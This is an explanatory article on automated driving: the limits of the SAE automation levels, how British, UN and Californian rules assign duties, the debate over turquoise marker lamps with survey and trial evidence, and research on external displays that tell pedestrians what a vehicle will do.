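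The comparison assumes that people respond equally often under all three designs, but they might respond less often under the third. A user who knows that the car will stop by itself has less reason to look away from a film, and more unanswered requests to take over would mean more cars stopped on motorways. The third design is still better unless this effect is large, because a stopped car with its hazard lights on is much less dangerous than a moving one without a driver.

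Critics complain that this best design has no level of its own. It is not Level 4, because it expects a person to respond, and it does more than Level 3 requires. SAE's first edition, in 2014, covered it under "high automation", which included systems that alerted a human several seconds ahead and reached a minimal risk condition if the human failed to act. The 2016 revision excluded the design by redefining Level 4 as needing no human response.

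SAE's reply is that J3016 lets a carmaker build the better design and call it Level 3, but the standard also allows worse designs to carry the same label.

Regulators have closed most of this gap. China's compulsory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires a Level 3 system to stop the car if the user does not take over, as Regulation 157 does, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Chinese standard will apply to new vehicle types first and to all types from 1 July 2028.

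The guarantee at Level 4 can also be weaker than it sounds. A feature that pulled over every kilometre and waited for its owner to drive back into traffic would meet the definition as long as it always pulled over successfully, even though other drivers would not want it on a motorway.

### Misuse of the levels

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the best-known case that the levels fail in public debate. In *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user*, Koopman (2021) blames the confusion largely on the standard being written from an engineer's point of view rather than a driver's. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a public-education coalition, published a version of the argument as *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, which refers to misuse, "even abuse", of the terms.

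Koopman proposes describing vehicles by mode of operation, to tell the people involved what they have to do. The modes include assistive, in which a person drives with help; supervised, in which the vehicle drives and a person watches over it; and autonomous, in which no person is responsible for the driving. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* presents the modes as a complement to the levels for public discussion, while engineers keep using J3016. SAE could accept this approach, since it also wants to make the human's role clear.

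Another classification, Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, is based on types of trip. These include trips where you must drive the whole way, those where you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", and those where you must drive if prompted "in order to reach your destination". Without using level numbers, this wording separates Level 3 from a Level 4 motorway feature more clearly than J3016 does.

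For a pedestrian, both alternatives have the same weakness as the levels, because they describe the duties of someone inside the vehicle. A person at the kerb could usefully learn from the label "autonomous" that nobody on board is responsible for noticing them. But the label would apply to both the campus shuttle and the robotaxi, so the student at the fence would still not know how the two differ.

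Koopman's campaign is more persuasive on testing. *(Obsolete article) Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing* (2021) objects that the levels are based on "design intent", although the public is exposed to how a company actually operates its vehicles. Its main example is the "beta" programme for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, in which ordinary owners tried out unfinished software on public roads. California required permits for testing vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020 that its city-streets feature was Level 2, so the owners' programme did not need a permit. Yet a Tesla driving itself through a junction under an untrained owner's supervision posed at least as much risk to a nearby cyclist as a Level 4 prototype with a professional at the wheel, which did need one.

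SAE argues that the levels have to be based on a system's design. If a watchful safety driver made every prototype a Level 2 car, the label would depend on the staffing and give engineers no information about the system. SAE also says that J3016 imposes no requirements on anyone, so one could blame California for the gap. But SAE lists helping lawmakers with "questions of scope" among the standard's purposes, and this gap is a problem of scope. When a rule takes its scope from the levels, the manufacturer's stated intentions determine who is covered, unless a regulator is ready to challenge them.

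The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* makes the same complaint about marketing. It argues that companies interpret the levels as they please because there is no arbiter, and that the levels should be scrapped and replaced. That seems too strong, because advertisers would stretch any terms that nobody polices, including Koopman's. The remedy is a regulator with power over marketing claims, and Britain has legislated for one.

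### Where the law draws its lines

Three recent sets of rules are based on what a vehicle must do on the road, but they differ in how much they use the levels.

| | What other road users are owed | Who answers for a breach | Use of the SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Driving that is safe and legal, judged against careful and competent human drivers | The company authorised to put the vehicle on the road, and a licensed operator if no one on board is in charge | None |
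| UN rules adopted in June 2026 | Driving that causes no collisions, follows traffic rules and does not disrupt traffic unreasonably | The manufacturer, to the national authority | Replaced by two categories of the UN's own |
| California | Compliance with the traffic law that binds human drivers | The manufacturer, to the DMV | Used to decide which vehicles the rules cover |

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than average human driving, because average drivers are sometimes tired or distracted by their phones. It is similar to the one British courts already use to judge careless driving. Pedestrians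 can therefore expect roughly the standard of driving that the law already requires of human drivers.

The Act divides features by whether they need a user-in-charge, a person on board who is in a position to take control but is not driving. This division does not follow the levels. A Level 3 user on a motorway would be a user-in-charge, and so would a person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car who is expected to drive after the exit. A user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must respond to a request to take over. A vehicle with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, needs a licensed operator to deal with problems on its journeys.

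If the vehicle jumps a red light while driving itself, the regulator can fine the authorised company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The Act also lets ministers restrict marketing terms that could mislead people into thinking a car drives itself, which provides the arbiter that critics of the levels have asked for. An injured pedestrian claims against the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and need not prove which part of the software was at fault. The government has planned to start the whole scheme in the second half of 2027.

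Under the Act, the Level 4 robotaxi would need an authorisation that specifies where and in what circumstances it may drive itself. The campus shuttle, also Level 4, would probably not need one if the public has no access to its track, because the Act concerns roads and other public places.

The United Nations vote of June 2026 covered two texts. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can choose to write into their own law. The other is Regulation 185, under which a vehicle approved in one country is acceptable in others that apply it. UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but Regulation 185 will take longer. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot be in force before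 the end of January 2027.

The draft UNECE regulation's general standard resembles Britain's. An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes more specific duties from the draft. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it cannot avoid one it must aim to make it less severe. These duties cover a pedestrian who steps out without looking as well as one on a crossing, but if the vehicle could not have stopped in time for the careless pedestrian, the system need only aim to make the collision less severe.

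The rules do not define these phrases numerically. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, then monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records Japan's representative explaining that the rules rely more on these tools than on pass-or-fail tests. This is sensible for a vehicle that meets many variations of the same junction. It also means that pedestrians cannot look up how soon a vehicle must brake and have to trust the authority that reviewed the safety case.

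The UN rules use two categories instead of Levels 3 to 5. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that ADSF-1 features need a fallback user and ADSF-2 features do not. If the user fails to respond, an ADSF-1 vehicle must still bring itself to a safe and controlled state, so the UN rules require a stop that SAE's definition of Level 3 does not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's April 2026 proposal to clarify in the guidance to these rules that vehicles in both categories must aim to stop in a safe place and within the traffic rules when they leave their operational design domain.

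The draft regulation requires the manufacturer to describe the domain in detail, including the other road users the vehicle will meet, so the difference between the fenced shuttle and the robotaxi would at least be documented. It also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, which J3016 does not. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a British proposal to explain that ordinary interaction, such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn, does not count as disruption even if others have to slow down.

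A second British proposal would require vehicles to have a strategy for detecting and obeying instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. These could be instructions to pull over, give way, move aside or avoid a road, given by siren, voice or written sign. An ADSF-1 vehicle could hand over control to its user, while a driverless one could rely on remote help or even let the officer drive it. Such a strategy would help an officer at a crash scene far more than knowing the vehicle's level.

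In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed that the negotiators include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some delegates asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The negotiators left the question for later, but noted that the draft already lists animal behaviours as carefully as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

In California, police can't write a robotaxi a traffic ticket because it has no driver to cite. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, allows an officer who sees a driverless vehicle break traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from July 2026. The notice itself carries no fine, but it goes to the DMV, which can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit. That may deter a company more than a fine would, because losing the permit takes the whole fleet off the road, but it depends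 on the DMV being willing to act on repeated minor offences.

The duty is the easiest of the three to understand, because the vehicle must follow the same rules as everyone else on the road. A pedestrian who knows how a law-abiding driver behaves at a crossing knows what the manufacturer owes them. The same law requires driverless fleets to give emergency crews a two-way voice link and to obey official messages telling vehicles to leave or avoid an area.

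California still uses the levels to decide which vehicles need its permits, and this approach has the weakness that Tesla's case exposed. But among vehicles that need a permit, the obligations to cyclists are the same at every level.

All three sets of rules give the public a standard and someone accountable for meeting it, but a cyclist can't learn from them how a particular robotaxi will act when a lorry blocks the lane. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, proposes a plain-language "safety contract" in which companies would explain how their vehicles behave around emergency crews, school buses, blocked lanes, cyclists and pedestrians. It would suit predictable situations, and city officials could hold a company to it. But to use it, a pedestrian would have to have read it and recognise the approaching car as one it covers.

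## Whether a vehicle should show that it is driving itself

Most robotaxis are fairly easy to recognise because they have an empty driver's seat and a rack of sensors on the roof. A private car, however, can look the same whether its owner or an ADS is driving.

The usual proposal is a blue-green marker lamp. In late 2026, American and UN officials were both drafting rules for these lamps, while carmakers argued against making them compulsory.

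### Reasons to mark the vehicle

*Turing's Red Flag* (2015), an early argument for marking, proposes a law requiring autonomous systems to identify themselves. Its title recalls a Victorian law that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. The paper compares its proposal to California's 2004 rule that toy guns shown in public must be transparent or brightly coloured, so that nobody mistakes them for real guns. Nevada's AB 511, the first law to allow autonomous vehicles on public roads, did not require them to identify themselves as autonomous.

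On this view, people have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, even if they would do nothing differently. The paper also gives practical reasons. A driver following an autonomous car towards a changing traffic light could expect it to stop, and so would not have to brake hard. In fog, a driver behind such a car could assume that its radar shows a clear road ahead.

Both examples depend on the car driving well, and a marker lamp is no evidence that it does. Relying on the radar of the car in front in fog is also risky, because the driver behind may follow too closely to stop in time when that car brakes.

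A British learner driver's L-plate is a better model. A driver behind who sees the plate knows to leave more room, even without knowing what the learner will do next. A marker lamp could do the same for a car that brakes earlier than most people would, or waits longer for a gap in traffic.

The most convincing reason, though, is that a lamp would help the police enforce the law. Suppose an officer on a motorway draws level with a car whose driver is watching a film. This may be legal at Level 3 but not at Level 2, and the officer can't tell which level is engaged by watching the car. A reliable lamp would show this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory gave enforcement as one of its reasons for supporting the lamps in September 2026, along with social acceptance and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles.

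A lamp would also help other road users distinguish self-driving cars from the remotely driven vehicles described earlier. An empty car with its lamp lit is driving itself. If the rules required lamps, an empty car moving with its lamp off would probably have a remote human driver.

### Reasons not to

In April 2026 the international carmakers' association, OICA, told the UN's working party on vehicle lighting that the industry did not want a compulsory lamp. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper, OICA argued that nobody had demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads, and that a lit lamp could attract violence and cargo robbery and put children at risk. It also warned of hacking and fake lamps.

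The lamp affects some of these risks more than others. A thief who wants to stop a truck with no cab can already see that nobody is driving it. The lamp matters more for a vehicle that looks ordinary, such as a car with two children in the back and nobody in front at night, when the windows are dark. It could also single out such a car for people who like to test automated vehicles by stepping out in front of them or cutting in. There is evidence from the road on how often people do this.

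A fake lamp is a serious problem because the real lamp is most useful for showing police officers that the person at the wheel may look at a phone. If an owner fits a turquoise light to a Level 2 car, perhaps because it looks modern, an officer could wrongly conclude that the driver doesn't have to watch the road.

Critics also object to adding another light to vehicles that already have headlamps, brake lights, indicators and hazard lights. When a Level 3 car is stopping because its user has not responded, few people would work out what a turquoise light meant among the hazard lights and indicators.

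The remaining objection to a label is that if an ADS follows traffic law and drives like a careful human, other people can treat its car like any other. This is persuasive for a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but less so for the officer beside the film-watcher, who wants to know about the person in the seat rather than how well the car is driving.

### What people say they want

In a survey of 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021, 86% agreed that "it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself" (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, *Driverless Futures?*, 2022).

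The researchers also gave a shorter version of the survey to 80 experts, whom they recruited through their own contacts and specialist online forums. The experts were much less keen on identification than the public, but the report gives incompatible figures. It has 46% of the experts agreeing with the statement and 61% rejecting it, which adds up to 107%, so at least one figure must be wrong. It also puts rejection at 77% among experts directly involved in developing the technology. The gap between experts and the public is large on either figure, but a sample of 80 recruited this way cannot show how large it is for experts in general.

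For the American version, Tennant and colleagues surveyed 1,890 people in early 2022, including 152 from the county around Phoenix, where self-driving vehicles had been on the streets for several years. American and British opinion on transparency was similar.

The British answers suggest a reason for the public's view. In the same survey, Tennant and colleagues found that 86% wanted self-driving vehicles to follow the same rules as other road users, but 77% wanted them to drive more cautiously than humans. The researchers say people want these cars to blend in but still be identifiable as different. The two wishes are compatible if the lamp works like an L-plate, because a following driver may want to know that the car ahead follows the same rules but drives more cautiously.

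China has submitted a newer survey to the UN, covering 4,865 people in 26 provinces. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 83.6% supported fitting marker lamps to vehicles with an ADS, and respondents' priority was making them visible from behind. But only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the vehicle.

The Chinese respondents also described how they would react to such a vehicle.

| Road user | Reported reaction | Share |
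|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Hesitate | 72.3% |
| Drivers | Change lanes to keep away | 64.0% |
| Cyclists | Slow down | 78.1% |

These reactions are the opposite of bullying, but they are not obviously good for safety. A pedestrian who hesitates loses a few seconds, whereas a driver who changes lanes to avoid a car that was driving well creates a new risk. If nearly two-thirds of drivers did this on a busy motorway, a lamp meant to make traffic more predictable would make it less predictable. However, people often do not do what they say in surveys they would do.

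Cyclists gave similar reasons after encountering an automated vehicle in person. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), most of the 37 participants wanted to be able to tell automated vehicles from conventional ones, citing safety, predictability and knowing who is accountable after a crash. They suggested signs, markings or a distinctive vehicle design. A smaller group saw no need for a label because they trusted the system, thought a sign might distract them, or preferred to treat all vehicles alike.

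### How a marker lamp works

Turquoise is available because most other colours already have a meaning on the road. Headlamps are white, brake lights are red and indicators are usually amber. Many countries reserve blue for emergency vehicles.

SAE International's standard for the lamp, J3134, is separate from J3016, which defines the levels. It dates from 2019, and GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp* (2025) records that it was under a five-year review in October 2025. NHTSA drew on J3134 for a proposal it announced on 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). At the UN, the lighting experts' group GTB produced technical specifications in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises.

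| | US proposal, October 2026 | UN draft specifications, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are lamps compulsory? | No | Yes, at the front and rear; at the sides, depending on vehicle length |
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green (turquoise) |
| Position | One or two lamps at the front, at the rear and on each side | Front, rear and sides |
| Minimum height | 15 inches (about 380 mm) | 250 mm |
| When lit | An ADS is driving and no occupant has to watch the road | Fully automated mode only |
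| Switching | All lamps on and off together, without flashing | Automatic, with no manual switch |

Under the American proposal, a single front or rear lamp must be on the vehicle's centreline, and a pair must be level and evenly spaced. Potter adds in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that manufacturers could not put extra cyan lights along the body. These restrictions should make the lamp easier to recognise across makes of car.

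Automatic switching matters because a driver who could turn the lamp on by hand could use a phone and pretend the vehicle was driving itself. It cannot stop an owner from wiring up a separate light, which is presumably why the Chinese survey's conclusions include enforcement against unauthorised lamps.

The UN draft gives the brightness in candela, a measure of the light sent in a particular direction. A candle gives roughly one.

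| UN draft, June 2026 | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Front lamps | 50 to 300 candela | 10 to 125 candela |
| Rear lamps | 20 to 120 candela | 4 to 42 candela |

A marker lamp must be bright enough to see in sunlight but must not dazzle at night. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GTB pointed out in November that the front lamp's maximum of 300 candela is below the 400-candela minimum for daytime running lamps. On a car with both, the turquoise marker lamp will therefore be the dimmer one. It also cannot simply replace a daytime running lamp, although the drafters have discussed letting it do so.

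The Japanese laboratory proposed that when the marker lamp and the indicators share a position, the lamp should go out on the side where an indicator is flashing. This keeps the indicator easy to see, but a cyclist on that side would see the turquoise light disappear just as the car prepares to turn, and might think that a human had taken over.

Trailers are harder still, because they hide the lamps on the back of the truck. GTB has proposed foldable reflective markers for the sides and rear of a trailer, which need no power and would fit any trailer. But someone would have to fold them away when a human driver takes over at the motorway exit, or they would wrongly show drivers behind that the truck was driving itself for the rest of the journey.

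The American and UN texts may also treat test vehicles differently. If a Level 4 prototype is driving itself while a trained employee watches the road, the lamp would stay off under the American proposal because someone on board is supposed to be watching. GlobalAutoRegs describes a September version of the UN draft in which the lamp comes on automatically when an ADS performs the dynamic driving task. Read literally, that wording would turn the lamp on in the same prototype. The American proposal is more useful to an officer who wants to know whether the person in the seat may look away, while the UN wording better shows what is controlling the car.

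### What a pedestrian cannot learn from the lamp

A lit lamp does not identify a vehicle's level or its operational design domain. A Level 3 car with a fallback-ready user would show the same light as a robotaxi with nobody aboard, although an officer who waves at them can expect a human to take over only in the Level 3 car. The fenced campus shuttle and the city robotaxi from the previous section would also show the same light if both had lamps.

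More importantly for someone about to cross, the lamp does not show whether the vehicle has detected them. It stays lit whether the car is slowing for a pedestrian or has missed them completely. A person who thinks the turquoise light means the car has seen them could be killed. Some designers want to add messages about what the vehicle is about to do, which is a separate proposal with its own experiments.

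But the lamp does prevent one mistake, because a pedestrian who knows what it means will not take a smile from a Level 3 user as a sign that the user will brake. In late 2026 this benefit is small, because the Level 3 systems described earlier work mainly on roads that exclude pedestrians. On city streets most automated cars are robotaxis, which usually have nobody in the driver's seat for a pedestrian to misread.

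The absence of a lamp tells a pedestrian less if lamps are optional than if they are compulsory. Suppose that 40 of every 100 vehicles on a street are driving themselves and half of those have lamps. Eighty vehicles then show no turquoise light, and a pedestrian who assumes that they all have human drivers is wrong about 20 of them, or one in four. If only 2 in 100 vehicles drive themselves, and half of those have lamps, the same assumption is wrong for one unlit vehicle in 99. Optional lamps may therefore seem to work well at first but become less informative as automated vehicles spread.

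### Where the rules stand

In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to get approval for the turquoise lamps in the United States. California approved them for test cars for two years, and Nevada approved them for production cars from the 2026 model year. Potter says the company tested the lamps in both states between 2023 and 2025 with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. Mercedes-Benz had shelved Drive Pilot in the United States by January 2026, so few people in Nevada have probably seen the lamps lit on a customer's car.

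NHTSA's proposal would make the lamps legal nationwide without requiring them. According to EconoTimes, the agency said that a shared signal might help other road users, but it did not quantify any safety benefit and said it had too little information to make the lamps compulsory. This supports OICA's point about missing evidence, and NHTSA, as a regulator, has no commercial interest in car sales. The public comment period closed on 25 November 2026.

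In its submissions to the UN, China has not settled on making a lamp compulsory. The conclusions of its survey favour a dedicated lamp and technical requirements that match those of other countries. Matching requirements make sense because Chinese vehicle makers sell in many markets, and a turquoise light that meant "automated" in China and "assisted" in Germany would be worse than no light.

The UN work has gone more slowly than its supporters hoped. GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025) records that in October 2025 experts from France and Japan backed lamps visible from all round the vehicle to everyone, including pedestrians, not only police. Japan's expert wanted the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, in time for the UN's main regulation on automated driving. The UN adopted that regulation in June, but the lamp rules were not ready.

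They had also become weaker. GTB's June specifications would have required lamps. By September the draft set out how to install them "if fitted", and a tentative line would have let countries ban their use. Each country could therefore require, allow or prohibit the lamps, even though the rules were meant to harmonise them. GlobalAutoRegs' *AV signalling* (2026) lists other questions the drafters had put to governments in July, including whether the lamps should work on parked vehicles and which existing lamps they could replace.

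The UN's lighting working party did not complete the regulation on marker lamps at its session of 20 to 23 October 2026. On 16 November, GTB was still submitting comments on the draft and a list of points left over from that session. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a task force of the working party scheduled an online meeting for 26 November to discuss the feedback, GTB's proposals and the Chinese survey. The task force could not have adopted the regulation then, because only the UN's forum on vehicle rules can do that, and the forum's November session had ended on the 20th. At the start of December 2026, the regulation is therefore still a draft, and the main regulation on automated driving could take effect early in 2027 without it.

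### Does knowing who is driving change anything?

The safety argument for lamps depends on people behaving more safely when they know a machine is driving. The cleanest way to test this is to keep the vehicle's behaviour the same and change only whether people believe a machine is driving.

In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and Technische Universität Berlin tested how pedestrians experienced an automated shuttle approaching them at different speeds on a campus in Chemnitz. The researchers simulated three modes: automated, driven by a human on board, and driven remotely by a human. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), participants generally rated the encounter as safe, comfortable and efficient. At higher speeds, they felt slightly less safe and less comfortable but found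 the encounter more efficient. The mode made no significant difference to how they experienced it.

This result is evidence against the idea that pedestrians need to know who is driving to feel safe. It also fits poorly with the Chinese survey, in which most pedestrians reported hesitating. People may imagine a more alarming vehicle when they answer a questionnaire than the one they meet. Pedestrians may also have felt safer on the campus than they would elsewhere. The cyclists interviewed in 2024 said they felt safe partly because the vehicle was slow and the setting was controlled, and a few had doubts about meeting the same vehicle in real traffic.

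The Chemnitz findings are also preliminary. A study with few participants can easily miss a moderate effect, so a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. Comfort ratings also don't measure crossing decisions. A pedestrian might feel equally comfortable in front of all three shuttles and still step out half a second earlier in front of one.

A lamp can have even less effect than accurate knowledge, because people first have to notice and understand it. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) tested signals on pedestrians outside the laboratory. Only 12.5% of those questioned thought the signals were noticeable, and none knew what they meant. Not everyone could tell that the vehicle was autonomous, which the paper presents as support for SAE's marker lamp. But these results also suggest that the lamp would achieve little unless manufacturers used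 a common design and someone taught the public what it meant.

A light on the front of a car also does not help pedestrians who don't look at the traffic. In that study's observations, most people did not look when they followed someone who was already on the crossing.

### A trial that could settle the safety question

Since the two sides disagree about the net effect on real roads, a randomised trial would be the best test. A company would fit lamps to all the vehicles in a fleet, switch them on in a random half each day, and leave the driving software unchanged. Researchers would then count conflicts, such as hard braking to avoid someone who stepped out or cut in. Injuries matter more, but they are too rare to measure in a trial of reasonable length.

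The number of conflicts needed can be estimated. Let *R* be the conflict rate with lamps on divided by the rate with lamps off. With equal distances driven in both conditions, and conflicts that occur independently, a trial needs a total of about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *R*)²

conflicts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If lamps cut conflicts by a fifth (*R* = 0.8), this comes to about 630. If they cut them by a tenth, it is about 2,800. A large robotaxi fleet might collect that many, depending on how broadly the researchers define a conflict.

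The main test should, however, use cars that look ordinary, such as the Level 3 saloons in China's pilots. The lamps would make less difference on robotaxis, because people can already recognise most of them. The researchers could also count how often other drivers changed lanes to get away from the test cars, as 64% of those surveyed said they would. The trial would need to run for months, since reactions to an unfamiliar light may fade, and people would have to know what the light meant.

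If conflicts fell and other drivers did not start swerving away, OICA would lose its best argument. If conflicts rose, that would be a strong reason to hide the lamp from pedestrians and other drivers and give the police another way to check who is driving, perhaps a radio signal. If a large trial found almost no difference, safety would not justify making every manufacturer fit one. The officer beside the driver watching a film would still want the lamp, and so would people who think they have a right to know, though counting conflicts can't settle whether they have that right.

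## The case for telling road users what the vehicle will do

A marker lamp can show that a machine is driving a car, but a person at the kerb mostly wants to know whether the car will stop. Human drivers often answer this with a nod, a wave or a glance. Since SAE counts such signals as part of the driving task, an ADS has to give them too. A robotaxi has no driver to gesture, so its maker has to supply a substitute, usually proposed as an external human-machine interface (eHMI).

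The argument is strongest where traffic rules don't settle who goes first. At an unmarked crossroads in Germany, vehicles from the right go first, and a vehicle turning left gives way to oncoming traffic. Under these rules, three cars can each have to wait for another until one driver waves another through. Slowing down can also be ambiguous. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All* that a car may slow to give way, out of caution, or because the situation is uncertain.

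The case for telling road users what the vehicle will do is weaker when it rests on SAE's definition. Cars already have indicators, brake lights and a horn, and nothing in J3016 implies that these are too few. Colley and colleagues also accept that road users seldom need explicit signals. Whether a robotaxi needs a new display therefore depends on how many encounters stay ambiguous with its existing signals and whether a display makes those encounters safer.

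### Four kinds of message

A display can carry very different messages. In the table, "intention" means only the manoeuvre that the ADS has planned.

| Content | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Automated driving" | An ADS is driving |
| Detection | "Pedestrian detected" | The ADS has detected the person reading the message, not just someone nearby |
| Intention | "Stopping" | The car will carry out the planned stop |
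| Instruction | "Walk" | No vehicle will hit a person who walks |

A message that the car has detected a pedestrian is the closest equivalent to eye contact. One participant in Colley and colleagues' experiment asked for a sign that the car had recognised them. But a car can detect a pedestrian and still drive on because it has priority.

Mark Colley and Enrico Rukzio had earlier distinguished eight types of message: instruction, command, advisory, answer, historical, predictive, question and affective. Affective messages convey emotion, and their meaning can be unclear. A pedestrian who sees the smile on the Smiling Car, a concept from the engineering firm Semcon, has to guess whether it means "detected" or "stopping".

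*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) compared 55 reviews and taxonomies of this research and found broad agreement that a vehicle should show its own state and intention, and should not advise or instruct other road users. Some experiments found that pedestrians prefer instructions, but reviewers still advise against them because people are less likely to misunderstand information about the vehicle, and because one instruction may not suit everyone who can see it. An ADS also controls only its own vehicle, so it cannot make other vehicles stop for a pedestrian it has told to cross.

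### When "you may cross" is false

Suppose a street has two lanes in the same direction. A robotaxi in the near lane stops for a pedestrian and displays "walk". A second car is approaching in the far lane at 50 km/h, and the robotaxi blocks its driver's view of the pedestrian.

If each lane is 3.5 m wide and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, they enter the far lane after 2.5 seconds and leave it after 5. The second car covers about 35 m in 2.5 seconds and 69 m in 5. If the car was between 35 m and 69 m away when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb and does not brake, it will reach the crossing while the pedestrian is in its lane.

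The message "walk" was false as soon as it appeared, whereas "stopping" would have been true and left the pedestrian with a reason to check the far lane. The robotaxi may well detect the second car, and a careful designer would have it withhold "walk" until the far lane was clear, but the message could still be no more reliable than the ADS's forecast of what another driver will do.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) put 45 people aged 20 to 28 in a similar position in virtual reality. Each crossed a street 18 times while the headset recorded where they looked. Automated cars approached in two lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In each trial, only the cars in one lane gave way. The cars in each lane displayed nothing, their own behaviour ("braking" or "driving"), or an instruction ("walk" or "stop").

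Ye and colleagues counted a participant as misled if the times they spent looking at the dangerous lane and waiting for it were both unusually short. They set the thresholds from trials in which the yielding cars had no display.

| Cars that give way | Display on the cars that do not | Misled when the yielding cars show "braking" | Misled when they show "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far lane | None | 11.1% | 53.3% |
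| Far lane | "Driving" | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Far lane | "Stop" | 11.1% | 46.7% |
| Near lane | None | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Near lane | "Driving" | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Near lane | "Stop" | 31.1% | 4.4% |

In the top row, "walk" misled 24 of the 45 people and "braking" misled 5, so the odds of being misled were about nine times higher with "walk". In the last two rows, "braking" misled more people than "walk", and it is not obvious why. The experiment therefore shows that instructions do a lot of harm when the dangerous car has no display, but not that they are always worse. In mixed traffic the dangerous car usually has no display, because cars driven by people don't have one.

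Pedestrians counted as misled were not necessarily hit, and the count would include anyone who quickly spotted a good gap between two cars. But Ye and colleagues also measured safety margins, defined as the time between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car arriving there. In the near lane, the average margin was 2.6 seconds with no displays. It fell to between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds when one lane had displays, and to between 1.2 and 1.9 seconds when both did. The researchers treat anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

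The effect sizes for these drops, measured as partial eta squared, were 0.045 and 0.145. Partial eta squared is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

Displays saved time when only one lane had them. Participants waited 11.7 seconds on average without displays, 8.9 when the near cars showed their own behaviour and 7.6 when they showed instructions (0.149). Participants also rated the instructions more useful and satisfying. People may therefore ask for the type of message that is most likely to lead them to walk in front of an ordinary car.

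### What 620 publications agree on

Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025. They searched four databases in July 2025, kept 512 of the 2,400 records and found 108 more papers in the reference lists of earlier reviews. One author coded every paper by hand, and a second checked a random tenth of the inclusion decisions. The team also searched for designs from 47 companies and for relevant regulations.

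They could not pool the results into an average effect because studies used the same name for different measures and ran under very different conditions. Instead, they report agreement among reviewers, many of whom presumably read the same experiments. This agreement is good evidence of what specialists recommend, but weaker evidence of what works on a street.

The specialists agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some way to interact, and that messages should be simple and easy to understand. They also want something to replace eye contact when a vehicle's movement doesn't make clear what it will do.

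Researchers disagree on whether telling road users what a vehicle will do requires a display. De Winter and Dodou set out both sides in a review that Tran and colleagues draw on. Critics say that pedestrians don't need displays because they already go mainly by a vehicle's movement, and that displays compete with traffic for people's attention. Supporters reply that road users want displays, and that a display can correct a misreading of the vehicle's movement or convey things that movement cannot, such as whether a machine is driving.

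Tran and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no question with three others: when a display helps, whom it helps, and which design helps. They suggest a minimal set of signals for every vehicle, with extras for particular places or groups. This approach is sensible for designers, but regulators still face the original question because someone has to decide whether the minimal set includes anything beyond existing lamps.

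The research also focuses heavily on pedestrians, who feature in 424 of the publications, compared with 73 for drivers and 51 for cyclists. Only 14 studies covered malfunctions, misleading signals and similar problems, and only 10 covered places where automated vehicles were already running.

### What companies have put on the road

Few of these designs have been used outside laboratories and motor shows. Tran and colleagues found 29 concepts for passenger vehicles, including projected zebra crossings and headlamps that resemble eyes, but only 10 deployments, some of which hardly use displays.

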